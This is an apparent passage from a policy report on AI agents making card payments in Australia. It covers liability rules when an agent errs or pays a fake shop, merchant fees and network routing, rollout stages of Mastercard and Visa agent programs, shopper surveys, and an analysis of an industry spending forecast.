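A limit can also be wrong before anyone signs it. In Aviv and colleagues' attack, for example, the mandate was for US$80 when the camera cost US$50. A bank would have a signature for the full amount. The cardholder could complain that the shop or the agent had misled them, but could hardly say they had not authorised the payment.

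### The agent books the wrong session

If the agent pays A$46 for Tuesday afternoon tickets, the cardholder will probably bear the loss. They consented to a purchase of up to A$50 from Harbour Cinemas, so the bank can treat the payment as authorised. A chargeback would probably fail because the cinema supplied the tickets it described. The Australian Consumer Law gives no claim against the cinema for the same reason. The cinema may agree to exchange the tickets, or the company behind the agent may offer a refund to keep the customer.

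The cardholder's best argument under the Code rests on a clause about malfunctions, which protects customers from loss when a system belonging to any party to a shared electronic network fails to complete a transaction "in accordance with a user's instructions". The Code's list of such parties includes "third party payment initiators", which could describe the company that runs the agent. If so, an agent told to buy for Saturday that bought for Tuesday arguably malfunctioned. The Code forbids the bank from avoiding its obligation by blaming that company, or from sending the customer there to complain.

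A bank would answer that the clause covers payments, not purchases, and that the payment system worked because the right cinema received the right amount. This is probably the more natural reading, since the usual case is a cash machine that debits an account without dispensing the notes. But ASIC wrote the clause before agents existed as a separate step, and its wording could still support the cardholder's argument.

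A cardholder who had confirmed a cart marked "Tuesday" would have almost no claim against anyone, because they would have approved the agent's mistake.

### A fake shop deceives the agent

Suppose the agent pays A$48 to a copy of the Harbour Cinemas website and no tickets arrive. The cardholder has a good chance of getting the money back through a chargeback, because non-delivery is a permitted reason whether a person or an agent chose the shop. The acquirer must then recover the money from a seller that may have disappeared, and if it can't, it bears the loss. Chargebacks give cards a practical advantage over bank transfers. The Code's process for mistaken internet payments covers mistyped account details in transfers but expressly excludes scams.

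The cardholder may also have a claim under the Code if they had permitted payments only to the real Harbour Cinemas, because a payment to anybody else would fall outside their consent. The Code protects cardholders from unauthorised payments caused by a merchant's fraud. If the cardholder had let the agent buy from any cinema, the payment would look authorised and this protection would not apply.

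It is less certain who bears the loss when the fake shop sends something worthless instead of nothing, or when the cardholder notices after the chargeback deadline. From 31 March 2027, the cardholder could seek compensation under the Scams Prevention Framework, but would have to persuade the bank or AFCA that deceiving their agent was a scam. Unless the government adopts automatic compensation, they would also have to show that a regulated business had failed in its duties. The agent's operator is not a regulated business unless it also provides a designated service, even though it may have been best placed to notice the misspelt web address.

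### The cardholder regrets the purchase and blames the agent

A cardholder who gets the tickets they asked for and then changes their mind should bear the loss. They authorised the payment, the cinema did what it promised, and the Australian Consumer Law does not entitle them to a refund for a change of mind. Although the rules are clear, it may be hard to establish what happened. A cardholder who regrets the purchase can easily claim that the agent booked the wrong day, and an honest customer whose agent did make that mistake would say the same thing.

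Signed records are most useful here. If the cardholder confirmed the cart, the shop can produce the cardholder's signature on the exact session and price. If the cardholder only set limits, the shop would also need the original request, which the agent's operator may hold and may have no duty to share. Without that request, a bank deciding a claim risks either paying a dishonest customer or leaving an honest one with the cost of the agent's error.

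Under the Code, banks must be able to generate enough records to trace transactions and correct errors. A bank can meet this requirement with its payment records, which do not normally identify the session. The Code therefore does not ensure that there is evidence to show whether the agent acted wrongly or the customer simply regrets the purchase.

### The Reserve Bank's review

The Reserve Bank of Australia opened a wide review of payments regulation with an Issues Paper on 25 June 2026. Parliament had expanded the bank's powers in December 2025 to cover more payment systems and more of the companies involved in them. In the paper, the bank asks which issues to address first, including mobile wallets, transfers between accounts and payment security. The part on AI agents covers disputes, the fees that shops might pay and their choice of card network.

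In its paragraph on disputes and liability, the Reserve Bank considers future agents that make "more autonomous payments decisions". It expects disputes over whether the consumer intended to pay and whether the purchase met their expectations, as well as new categories of fraud. It warns that these could make payments more complicated to operate and add costs for shops and payment companies. The Bank does not say here who should bear a loss or propose a rule. It asks only whether there are problems with competition, efficiency or financial safety that might call for regulation.

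Submissions closed on 7 August. The Reserve Bank planned to publish a list of priorities by the end of 2026 and to start consulting on them by mid-2027. It does not appear to have published the list by 5 December. Even if the list includes AI agents, the bank may leave consumer liability to other agencies, because the paper excludes matters that they are reviewing or have recently reviewed. Treasury has said it will review the ePayments Code.

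### Whether Australia needs new liability rules

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the present rules. The Code already deals with payments that someone else makes for a cardholder, chargebacks already cover missing and misdescribed goods, and AFCA can apply general principles to unusual facts. Australian agents have so far made few payments, so legislators would be guessing which disputes will be common. The fake-shop case supports keeping the rules, since a chargeback should usually work. The wrong-session case counts against it, because the cardholder probably pays for an error they neither made nor could have prevented.

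Mastercard puts more weight on evidence, and Fourez expects the audit trail to resolve disputes. It plausibly could when the parties disagree about a fact it records, such as the spending limit. But even if everyone agrees that the cardholder asked for Saturday and the agent bought Tuesday, they still need a rule to decide who pays.

The Emerging Payments Association Asia, an industry group, argues that such rules are missing. In July, Bacudo (2026) reported in *HSBC joins Asia AI payments group on liability rules* that the association had set up a working group with HSBC as its founding member. Across much of the region, she wrote, the rules do not clearly define who is responsible when an agent pays outside its mandate. She also cited the International Monetary Fund's view that liability rules assume human intent and direct causation. That view is only partly true of the ePayments Code,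 which can require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment without a finding of fault. But the view does apply to the difficulty of deciding what a cardholder has authorised.

New rules could also cost a lot if they made banks pay for the losses. In Britain, the sending and receiving payment companies share the cost of reimbursing victims who were tricked into making bank transfers. Bacudo reported an analysis suggesting that a similar model for agents could expose payment companies to substantial costs, because software can approve many payments quickly. Banks might also worry that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. On scams, the Australian Banking Association similarly wanted the Scams Prevention Framework to keep encouraging consumers "to take sensible steps to avoid being scammed" (ABA, 2026).

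The four cases suggest a narrower change. The Code could state that a payment outside a cardholder's recorded limits is unauthorised, which would settle the overspending case. For mistakes within the limits, it would make more sense to hold the agent's operator responsible than the bank, because the operator can improve the agent and the bank usually cannot see what the cardholder asked for. The operator would also need to belong to AFCA or a similar scheme, because otherwise cardholders would find it too expensive to enforce their rights. Such a rule would still require a way to tell whether the agent made a mistake or the customer simply regretted the purchase, so it would work best alongside signed records.

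Britain is considering related questions in a general reform of its payment law. The Treasury's consultation, which closed on 6 October, is meant to keep the rules suitable as agentic AI develops, according to *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

*Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the Asian working group held its first session at the Singapore FinTech Festival in November and began a 12-month programme. The group covers Australia, India, Japan, Korea, Singapore and Vietnam, and its questions include who bears the loss when an agent's transaction goes wrong. It aims for compatible but not identical rules across the region, and plans to submit recommendations in 2027 to APEC, the forum for Asia-Pacific economies. The recommendations would not bind Australia, and members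 can take part without committing to endorse them. The advisory committee includes no consumer organisation. Its seven members are HSBC, Mastercard, PayPal, Amazon, J.P. Morgan, Hello Clever and Unlimit, all businesses with a commercial interest in how losses are shared.

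## What agent payments could mean for shops' costs and choices

A shop can lose the whole sale if a purchase is disputed, but it also pays a fee on every card purchase. The fee depends partly on the card. In January, the agent bought the cinema tickets with a CBA debit card, and most Australian debit cards let the shop choose between two networks. The agent paid for the Thredbo booking with a Westpac credit card, which doesn't give the shop that choice and usually costs it more.

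### Two networks on one card

A dual-network debit card works on eftpos, Australia's domestic debit network, and on either Mastercard or Visa. The Reserve Bank of Australia expects large banks to issue these cards and says they make up about 92 per cent of debit cards issued in Australia, so the CBA card was very probably one.

With least-cost routing, a shop's payment provider automatically sends debit payments through whichever network on the card costs the shop less. The Reserve Bank's *Review of Merchant Card Payment Costs and Surcharging* (2026) explains that most providers either send every debit payment to eftpos, which is cheaper on average, or send only those above a certain amount. Very few use dynamic routing, which compares prices for each payment. One large acquirer told the bank that a simple threshold would deliver almost 90 per cent of the savings from dynamic routing at much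 lower cost.

The published rates for interchange, the fee the acquirer pays to the cardholder's bank, show why the amount matters. The table compares the standard rates for a dual-network debit card used online with a token. The eftpos rates come from *Fees & disclosures* by Australian Payments Plus (AP+), the company that runs eftpos. The Mastercard rates, which took effect in April, come from its *Australia Intracountry DEBIT POS Interchange Rates* (2026).

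| Purchase | Through eftpos | Through Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| A$20 | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| A$48 | 4 cents | 4.8 cents |
| A$90 | 4 cents | 9 cents |
| A$300 | 30 cents | 30 cents |

For payments between A$5 and A$100, eftpos charges a flat 4 cents and Mastercard charges 0.10 per cent, so eftpos is cheaper above A$40. The fee on the pair of tickets in the earlier example would be 0.8 of a cent lower through eftpos, but the fee on a single A$20 ticket would be 2 cents lower through Mastercard. A big chain like Event Cinemas may have a special rate with either network.

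A shop's card costs include interchange, the networks' scheme fees and the acquirer's margin. SBS News reported Reserve Bank estimates that the total is under 0.5 per cent for eftpos and about 1 to 1.5 per cent for credit cards, with other debit cards in between. On A$48, that is less than 24 cents through eftpos and about 48 to 72 cents by credit card. These estimates predate the lower interchange caps of October 2026.

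Debit payments cost nearly 20 per cent less for businesses that have switched routing on, according to Reserve Bank data cited by AP+ (2026). Those businesses may differ in other ways, so routing may not explain the whole gap. A shop on a flat rate may see none of the saving directly. CommBank's *Card surcharging is ending soon* (2026) advertises a flat 0.99 per cent for in-store payments, or about 48 cents on A$48, whichever network carries the payment.

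Even so, such a shop can benefit from the competition. After eftpos began handling online payments in 2022/23, average scheme fees for online debit payments fell across all the networks, while fees for in-person payments rose. If agents' payments never went through eftpos, Mastercard and Visa would have less reason to keep their fees down.

### Routing on the internet

Online routing was available to 97 per cent of merchants at the end of 2025, but only three of 11 large providers had switched it on for most of their merchants. By June 2026 four had done so (Fat Zebra, Braintree, Stripe and Tyro), according to the Reserve Bank's *Update on availability and enablement of least-cost routing for merchants* (2026). CBA and Westpac, which also act as acquirers, each offered online routing to 59 per cent of their merchants, but CBA had switched it on for 1 per cent and Westpac for 11 per cent.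 For in-person payments with a physical card, 83 per cent of merchants across all providers had routing switched on. The figures leave out very large merchants, which may include EVT.

Online routing has lagged partly because eftpos came late to online payments. Some payment companies had already built their systems for Mastercard and Visa alone, and adding a third network cost money. The shop's payment gateway often has to do some of the work too, and may gain little from it. New ways to pay online tend to start with one international network and add eftpos later, if at all. The Reserve Bank understood that online payments through phone wallets still did not support routing in June 2026.

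### How agents could add to shops' costs

The Reserve Bank says payments by AI agents "may initially be limited to international card networks". It says it is not yet clear how or when shops might get a choice of debit network.

Tokens are probably part of the problem. Mastercard issues the agentic token and keeps the record of which card it represents, so a shop that receives only this token presumably can't send the payment through eftpos, even if the card works on both networks. For in-person payments, phone wallets deal with this by holding two tokens for the same card, one from each network. An agent could do the same, but the change might take years. In 2022 the Reserve Bank asked for routing to be available on wallet payments by the end of 2024. In mid-2026 it estimated that routing might be technically possible for more than half of the dual-network cards in wallets.

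During the earlier review of card costs, one card network told the Reserve Bank that routing on cost alone ignores differences in fraud protection and weakens the incentive to innovate. This gives some support for keeping agents' payments on one network, because Mastercard tags them so that the issuer can recognise them, and the tag might be lost if the payment went through eftpos. But eftpos could presumably add its own tag, so this is a better argument for delaying cost-based routing of agents' payments than for permanently exempting them from it.

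The agent may also choose the card, and the Reserve Bank warns that it might be configured to pick a payment method for its incentive programs instead of its low cost. On the estimates above, using a credit card instead of eftpos would cost the cinema at least 24 cents more on A$48, far more than the difference in debit interchange. The cardholder might be happy with this, since people already choose credit cards for the points.

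The Reserve Bank's other concern is that some agent payments carry an additional fee for the shop. The bank does not say how much the fee is or who charges it. Mastercard's April interchange schedule has no separate category for agents, so an extra charge in Australia would more likely be a scheme fee, a payment provider's fee or a commission for the company that runs the agent. The Reserve Bank's caps on interchange would not limit such a commission. A 1 per cent commission, for example, would add 48 cents to the cost of selling the two tickets.

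Small businesses have the least power to negotiate such fees. In its *Review of Payment Systems Regulation* (2026), a submission to the Reserve Bank, the Australian Small Business and Family Enterprise Ombudsman (ASBFEO) asked the bank to make agents a priority for 2027. The ombudsman wants shops to be able to set their own routing rules whether a person or an agent starts the payment. It also worries about chargebacks, since the fee for handling a dispute can exceed the value of the sale. It wants whoever has meaningful control over the purchase decision to be liable.

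Agent Pay lets shops recognise registered agents, so ASBFEO's description of agents as "invisible to both merchants and consumers" is too strong in its case. But a shop that recognises an agent may still not know why the agent chose a particular card.

The Australian Retail Council, an industry body, took a similar position in its August submission. It argued that the benefits of dual-network cards should not depend on how a payment starts, and that routing should be judged by the share of payments that actually go through the cheaper network. The 98 per cent availability that the Reserve Bank reported for June 2026 does not measure that share. The council wants early principles on choice, costs and liability, but no detailed rules until agent payments are better understood.

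The Reserve Bank's *Submissions on Review of Payments System Regulation* (2026) also lists public submissions from Mastercard, Visa, Australian Payments Plus, CBA, Westpac, Google and Stripe.

### Passing the fee on after the surcharge ban

Until 30 September 2026, a shop could recover the cost of accepting a card by adding a surcharge, and about 16 per cent of businesses did. On 1 October the Reserve Bank stopped prohibiting card networks from banning surcharges, and eftpos, Mastercard and Visa all introduced bans. The Reserve Bank's *Removal of Card Payment Surcharges From 1 October 2026* (2026) leaves a shop with these options if agents' payments cost it more:

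- It can raise its prices for everybody.
- It can charge a booking or service fee, as long as the fee applies however the customer pays.
- It can offer a discount for a cheaper way of paying.
- It can generally stop accepting a payment method, although few shops could afford to refuse every Mastercard just to avoid agents.

If Harbour Cinemas raised its A$3 booking fee to cover the cost of agents, people who book their own tickets would help to pay for those who use agents. The chain could instead charge the fee only on agents' orders. This might count as a service fee if it applied to every payment method agents could use. But if agents could pay only by card, it would closely resemble a card surcharge, and each card network interprets its own rules. A discount for paying another way would be safer, though an agent might ignore it unless its user had asked for the lowest total.

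The same reforms lowered shops' costs. The *Payments Monitor Newsletter* (2026) from AusPayNet, the payment industry's self-regulatory body, reports that the interchange cap for consumer credit cards fell from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent. On A$48, that cuts the maximum fee from 38.4 cents to 14.4 cents. The cap for debit cards fell from 10 cents to 8 cents or 0.16 per cent. The savings could more than offset a small fee for agents' payments if acquirers pass them on to shops.

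Shops may still find it hard to see what agents' payments cost them. The Reserve Bank now requires large acquirers to publish their fees every quarter as a percentage of the card transactions they handle. As long as agents make few payments, even a high fee on those payments would barely change the published percentage. More detailed statements for individual shops become compulsory in April 2027 and might help if they list agents' payments separately.

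### What shops could gain

Higher fees would matter less if agents brought in new customers. Information Age cited Adobe's finding that traffic to online shops from generative AI platforms rose 693.4 per cent in November and December 2025 compared with a year earlier. It also cited McKinsey's prediction that agentic commerce could be worth US$1 trillion in the United States by 2030. Adobe's figure counts visits, not purchases, and doesn't show how small the traffic was a year earlier. Not every purchase by an agent is an extra sale, because many people who send an agent to buy cinema tickets would otherwise have bought them on the website.

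The claim that agent payments could reduce fraud is better supported. Fraud on Australian cards came to A$913 million in 2024, or 78.8 cents for every A$1,000 spent, and about 90 per cent of it involved card details used remotely, mostly online. Shops usually bear the loss from online fraud, so they should benefit if restricted tokens replace more of the card numbers that thieves can reuse.

The benefit to Australian shops would be smaller than these totals suggest. Remote purchases from overseas sellers accounted for half of all the fraud, and the rate of remote fraud at Australian merchants has fallen since 2019. Tokens also don't prevent agents' mistakes, so a shop could see fewer stolen cards but more complaints from customers whose agents booked the wrong session.

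Tokens can also lower the shop's fee. On an A$48 debit purchase, eftpos interchange is 8 cents with a card number and 4 cents with a token. Mastercard's base rate in April was 0.20 per cent, or 9.6 cents, compared with 4.8 cents with a token. The October cap should have reduced the higher figure to at most 7.7 cents. An agent's payment could therefore cost the shop less in interchange than one made by typing in a card number. But Mastercard gives the lower rate only to payments that carry a particular identifier from its tokenisation program for merchants, and it is unclear whether agentic tokens carry it.

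Shops can also accept basic payments from agents without new software. But the optional checks on card details and instructions require work, so a small shop may start without the checks that would help it most in a dispute.

### Which agents a shop lets in

The best-known objections to outside shopping agents, such as eBay's ban, come from large international marketplaces. In August 2025, Amazon blocked AI companies from collecting its product data. Brands later complained that Amazon's own Buy for Me service was collecting their data without permission. Analysts cited by Information Age saw this as protectionism, with each company wanting the benefits of agents without giving rivals access to its customers.

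Shops have commercial reasons for caution even if an agent works perfectly. A person booking seats on a cinema's website may notice an offer on popcorn or join the loyalty program. An agent told to buy two tickets for under A$50 will probably do neither. Shops may also have to compete harder on price if an agent can check prices at every cinema in the city in a few seconds.

Australian retailers' representatives have been less hostile. The Australian Retail Council and ASBFEO objected to shops paying more, losing the choice of network and bearing new liabilities, but neither asked the Reserve Bank to keep agents out.

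A shop that checks agents' signatures through Web Bot Auth can decide which operators to admit. It might let any agent look at session times but allow only certified ones to buy. It has less control over unsigned agents, and extra checks to slow them down will also annoy human customers.

Many small shops may not decide for themselves whether to accept agent payments. They often sell through platforms such as Shopify, which provide the website and process the payments. Shopify appears to charge merchants an extra fee for using another company's payment service, an example many stakeholders raised with the Reserve Bank. Such a platform could also decide which agents its merchants accept and on what terms.

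Competition may also limit the choice. If a popular agent sends customers only to cinemas that accept its payments, a cinema that refuses may lose customers to a nearby one that accepts. Shops have had this problem with buy now, pay later services, which cost them more than cards but which businesses in some industries feel they have to accept.

### Could agents use eftpos or PayTo?

Australian Payments Plus does not appear to have announced a way for AI agents to pay through eftpos, but existing policy may give banks a reason to help build one. The Reserve Bank expects large issuers to make both networks on their dual-network cards available in every "form factor" they offer, such as plastic cards and phone wallets. If an agentic token counts as another form factor, a bank that enables Mastercard's version should enable an eftpos version too. The Reserve Bank has not said whether its expectation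 covers agents. It has said it would consider consulting on a binding standard if issuers did not meet the expectation.

Shops could also avoid cards altogether by using PayTo, which Australian Payments Plus also runs. The customer uses their banking app to approve an agreement that lets a business take payments from their bank account. The agreement can limit the amount and how often the business charges, so it already resembles the mandates that agents would need. PayTo could suit a regular grocery order better than a single trip to the cinema, because the customer would have to approve the agreement only once.

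No PayTo service for AI agents appears to have been announced either. PayTo payments by agents would also lack card chargebacks, which are the cardholder's best protection if an agent pays a fake shop. Account-to-account payments made up only 6 per cent of consumer payments in 2025. In its April 2026 *Consultation on the draft account-to-account vision*, the A2A Payments Roundtable, which includes the Reserve Bank and Australian Payments Plus, expects them to spread further into online shopping and names AI among the technologies changing the system. It leaves specific products to the industry.

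Mastercard may be the first to offer Australian shops an alternative to cards for agents' payments. In June it launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service for automated payments between software systems that supports bank accounts and stablecoins (digital tokens usually pegged to a currency) as well as cards, according to eCommerceNews Australia's *Mastercard launches machine payments for AI agents* (2026). If the service reached Australian bank accounts, shops could accept agents' payments without cards but still depend on Mastercard.

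## How far agent payments have moved from trials to ordinary use

The effect on shops depends on how many payments agents actually make. Announcements are a poor guide, because companies use words like "live", "pilot" and "launch" loosely. A live payment is one in which real money moves, but it can still be a single purchase made in front of an audience. It is more useful to separate four stages:

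- Demonstration: companies stage one or a few purchases to show that the technology works.
- Controlled trial: they test it within limits they have set, usually with chosen participants, to find out what goes wrong.
- Availability: ordinary customers can sign up and pay with their own cards.
- Regular use: many customers do so repeatedly. Only counts of payments or customers can establish this.

By December 2026, Agent Pay had launched in the United States, but its only publicly documented uses in Australia are demonstrations and controlled trials. Nobody appears to have published figures showing regular use of Agent Pay in any country.

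### The rollout by country

The table places the main developments, using the card networks' own announcements and, for Portugal, a report by The Paypers.

| Place and network | Date | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Mastercard | Late 2025 | Agent Pay launched for cardholders | Availability |
| Australia, Mastercard | January 2026 | An agent bought cinema tickets and booked a room | Demonstration |
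| New Zealand, Mastercard | February 2026 | An agent bought cinema tickets and booked a room | Demonstration |
| Malaysia, Mastercard | March 2026 | An agent booked a ride from Kuala Lumpur's airport | Controlled trial |
| Hong Kong, Mastercard | March 2026 | An agent booked a ride to the airport | Demonstration |
| Portugal, Mastercard | About April 2026 | An agent made a payment at an event in Lisbon | Demonstration |
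| Australia, Visa | April 2026 | Nine partners joined a testing program | Controlled trial |

Mastercard has added countries faster than new kinds of purchase. In New Zealand it reused Event Cinemas, IPSI, Matilda and a Westpac card, so the main change was the country. In Malaysia and Hong Kong, the same CardInfoLink agent booked rides from the transport company hoppa. The evidence from these four markets therefore covers essentially two combinations of agent and seller.

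In Hong Kong, HSBC and DBS took part in the main transaction, and Mastercard reported similar payments with cards from Citi, Hang Seng Bank, Standard Chartered and Mox Bank. If cards from six banks worked, the banks' systems are probably not the main obstacle to ordinary use.

Mastercard described only one of these, the Malaysian test with the banks CIMB and RHB, as taking place in a "controlled pilot environment". Mastercard (2026) concluded that agent payments were technically and operationally feasible there. It said that commercial deployment would follow in phases, with banks helping to educate consumers, but gave no dates.

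Paulo Raposo, Mastercard's country manager for Portugal, said that the country's cards were technically ready and that only commercial deployment remained. That may be a large step, because a customer with a suitable card still needs an agent that can use it, shops that accept the agent, and a bank prepared to handle complaints.

In March, Mastercard also announced live transactions across Latin America and the Caribbean. Maia Hojman, who runs Banco Falabella, called them "early transactions" that let the bank observe how AI purchasing fits into real shopping, according to Mastercard. The timing suggests that the Latin American pilots had not included a live payment by January, which gives some support to Capital Brief's count of Australia as the third country.

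The most recent expansion is in Thailand, where Mastercard and Krungthai Bank are adding payments from bank accounts, according to The Queenslander's *Mastercard and Krungthai Bank expand agentic commerce with bank account payments* (2026). No Australian bank appears to have announced anything similar.

### Whether Australians can use it yet

CBA and Westpac customers apparently could not use Agent Pay in December 2026. Neither bank appears to have announced a launch since January, and in June the Reserve Bank of Australia still described agent payments as trials.

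Some CBA and Westpac cards may already work with agentic tokens despite the lack of an announcement, because Mastercard had promised to equip cardholders worldwide soon after November 2025. If a registered agent opened to Australians, a customer might be able to add such a card without the bank advertising the service. But a bank that wanted customers to use agents would presumably tell them.

Visa's Agentic Ready program involves more of the Australian industry. Its nine early partners are ANZ, NAB, ING, St.George, Bank of Melbourne, BankSA, the lender Latitude Financial, the buy now, pay later company Zip, and Cuscal, which provides payment services to other financial institutions. Westpac owns St.George, Bank of Melbourne and BankSA, so the Westpac group is working with both card networks. CBA is not on Visa's list but took part in the Mastercard trial, so all four of Australia's biggest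 banking groups had some involvement in agent payments by the end of April.

Visa says the program lets banks and financial technology companies test agent payments in "controlled, production-grade environments", meaning systems built to the standard of real ones but with restricted use. The partners were also cautious. Kate Britton of ANZ called the program "a first practical step" and described the bank's approach as deliberate. Jennifer Davies of ING said the bank would "test and validate" a way to make such payments. Visa and its partners gave no date for a customer launch.

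Visa is aiming at a harder task than buying two cinema tickets. Alan Machet, its head in Oceania, described an agent that plans a family's weekly groceries across several supermarkets, balances price, diet and delivery, and then pays for everything at once. He contrasted this with early agent purchases inside a single seller's system. Mastercard's demonstrations resemble those early purchases fairly closely, but Visa did not report that anyone had completed the grocery shop.

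### ChatGPT's Instant Checkout

The best evidence of what happens after a launch comes from OpenAI's Instant Checkout, introduced in September 2025, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. It began with sellers on Etsy, a craft marketplace, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify shops would follow "soon", according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, so few payment products have started with a larger potential audience.

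OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, a little over five months after launching it, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reports that few merchants had adopted the feature and that less than 1 per cent of potential purchases went through, compared with an industry average of 3 to 4 per cent.

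The comparison is rough, because someone who asks a chatbot about shoes may be less ready to buy than someone who visits a shoe shop. The small number of merchants also limited what people could buy. The result still shows that a large audience and a working checkout are not enough to make people pay through an AI assistant, though it does not prove that shoppers refuse to.

OpenAI moved purchases to retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT, or back to their websites. In March, only the grocery delivery company Instacart offered checkout within its ChatGPT app. Shopify said it would not build one, and Etsy had no timetable. Walmart, which called the original feature "rudimentary", planned to bring its own shopping assistant, Sparky, into ChatGPT instead.

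OpenAI also improved ChatGPT's tools for finding and comparing products, which let a shopper upload a picture or set a budget, according to Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026). Surveys find that demand for AI in shopping is highest for these tasks.

### What shoppers say they want

In the PayPal and YouGov survey that Mastercard cited in January, 48 per cent of Australians had used AI assistants for shopping, 78 per cent expected such tools to become mainstream, and more than nine in ten were concerned about privacy and security. Mastercard did not give the sample size. PayPal, which commissioned the survey, sells payment services and would benefit if shopping agents became popular.

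Information Age describes the 48 per cent figure as the share who had used AI assistants for shopping searches, so it also doesn't measure payments. It would include a person who asked ChatGPT to suggest a birthday present and then bought it at a department store.

PayPal sponsored another survey in June 2026, this time with the e-commerce software company Commerce. Logica Research questioned 1,000 Australian adults who had bought something online in the previous month. Tarre (2026), in *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout*, reports these results:

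| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interested in trying an agentic shopping tool | 63 per cent |
| Want AI to play a greater role in their online shopping | 79 per cent |
| Already use AI tools when shopping online | About 20 per cent |
| Want AI assistance at the point of payment | 4 per cent |

If the sample was random, chance would move the 4 per cent figure by only about one percentage point either way, so the wording of the question matters more. If respondents had to choose the one stage where they most wanted help, few put payment first, but many of the others might still accept help with it. If they could choose several stages, few wanted help with payment at all, which is much worse for companies that want agents to pay. AdNews' *Australian shoppers want agentic AI* (2026) says shoppers "consistently" preferred help with research and comparison, which fits either reading.

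The two surveys also give different figures for how many people use AI for shopping, at 48 and 20 per cent. If both samples were reasonably large, the gap is too wide to be chance. The first survey may have counted anyone who had ever used an AI assistant, and the second only current users.

Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* reports a 2025 survey in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. About two-thirds of respondents said they "use or would use" shopping agents, for instance to shop faster or pay less. This wording combines people who already use agents with people who like the idea, so the result may mostly reflect interest. About half said they would stop using agents if they lost control over them.

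A larger survey helps explain the reluctance to let agents pay. YouGov questioned 8,451 adults in Australia, Britain, Germany and the United States, including 2,023 Australians, for Cognizant, a consultancy that sells AI services. Cognizant used the answers and interviews to calculate comfort scores from 0 to 100. Australians' comfort with AI scored 48 for learning about products, 30 for buying them and 40 for using them afterwards, according to Cognizant's *Savvy Australian Consumers eager to embrace AI shopping experiences*.

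Cognizant's *New minds, new markets* reports that price also mattered. Across the four countries, 28 per cent were comfortable with AI reordering a $25 item, but only 18 per cent with a $500 one. Three-quarters were unlikely to let AI reorder and pay for expensive items without their direct authorisation. These results suggest that people would more readily let an agent buy a cinema ticket than book a week's accommodation in Thredbo, and that requiring their approval would address much of the objection to both.

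Shops may be overestimating what their customers will accept. In Mastercard's *Adopt with intent*, 42 per cent of Australian merchants believed their customers were comfortable with autonomous payments. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 4 per cent of shoppers who wanted help at checkout, because people can be comfortable with something without wanting it. But the gap is a reason for shops to be cautious about spending heavily based on what merchants believe.

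Surveys like these are useful for comparing answers from the same people. When respondents in survey after survey prefer using AI for research to using it for payment, that preference is probably real, even though the sponsors would have liked a different result. The surveys can also show what worries people, such as losing control.

Surveys are poor at predicting how many people will pay. Respondents can say yes without committing to anything, and most have never used an agent that could complete a purchase, so each imagines a different product. A person who wants an "agentic shopping tool" may want only the price comparison. ChatGPT's users asked about products, but few used the button to buy them.

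People who say they are reluctant to use payment agents may also end up using them. Fourez of Mastercard argues that people will give agents more authority after repeated purchases go well, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). This is plausible, but testing it would require following the same customers over many purchases, and no such results are available for Agent Pay.

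### Where the A$670 billion forecast comes from

Mastercard wrote in its January release that "AI-powered, agentic commerce" could influence 55 per cent of Australians' consumer transactions by 2030, or as much as A$670 billion of spending. It attributed the estimate to "some research". A footnote preserved in nocash.ro's copy of the release, *AI commerce* (2026), identifies the source as Cognizant's *New minds, new markets* (January 2025).

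Cognizant's claim was different. It wrote that "AI-friendly consumers" would be responsible for up to 55 per cent of purchasing. The economic modelling came from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which explains its method in Oxford Economics' *The Influence of AI on Consumer Behaviour* (2025):

1. It scored British consumers on their use of devices and apps, their online shopping and their attitudes to technology. It called the top quarter "digital accelerators" and found that people under 45 and high earners were more likely to be among them.
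2. It used the survey of 8,451 people to check that younger people and high earners in the four countries also had more positive attitudes to AI, and to estimate how likely a person of a given age and income was to be an accelerator.
3. It forecast how much each age and income group would spend in 2030.
4. It multiplied each group's spending by the probability that its members were accelerators, and added up the results.

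As a formula:

accelerators' spending = sum over all groups of (probability of being an accelerator × the group's total spending)

If 100,000 well-paid 35-year-olds spend A$8 billion a year between them, and each has a 40 per cent chance of being an accelerator, the model adds A$3.2 billion to the total. That sum covers all kinds of spending, including petrol and haircuts, and would be the same if none of them ever let an agent buy anything. The forecast is therefore an estimate of how much people who tend to like technology will spend, rather than how much of that spending AI agents will handle.

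The 55 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the group, even as a forecast of spending. Cognizant says accelerators are 25 per cent of consumers. If a quarter of Australians did 55 per cent of the spending, each would have to spend on average about 3.7 times as much as everyone else. High earners spend more, but this gap is large, so the group in the forecast may be more than a quarter of consumers by 2030.

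The forecast changed in stages from one about a type of consumer to one about a type of technology. In its own announcement, Cognizant (2025) already called the accelerators' American spending "AI-influenced". Two months later, *AI could drive over half of consumer spending by 2030 in Australia* (Consultancy.com.au, 2025) quoted Cognizant's Australian manager, Rob Marchiori, as saying that 55 per cent of transactions would be "influenced by AI". Mastercard then replaced AI in general with agentic commerce.

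Mastercard also seems to have put an Australian dollar sign on a US dollar amount, which would make its figure about a quarter too low. Cognizant's report gives the figures for Britain, Germany and Australia in dollars alongside the American one, which suggests that all four are in US dollars. In September 2025, Cognizant's Australian office presented the same research in *Savvy Australians eager to embrace AI shopping experiences* (2025), which gives the total as 903 billion Australian dollars. That matches the report's figure if an Australian dollar is worth about 74 US cents.

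Mastercard has since published a much higher figure in *Adopt with intent*, which says nearly $1.5 trillion of Australian household spending could be "AI-influenced" by 2030. If A$670 billion were 55 per cent of all spending, total spending would be about A$1.2 trillion, less than the amount AI supposedly influences. If the 55 per cent were instead Cognizant's A$903 billion, total spending would be about A$1.6 trillion, and AI would influence roughly nine-tenths of it. The two Mastercard figures are evidently based on different ideas of influence.

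### Influencing a purchase and paying for it

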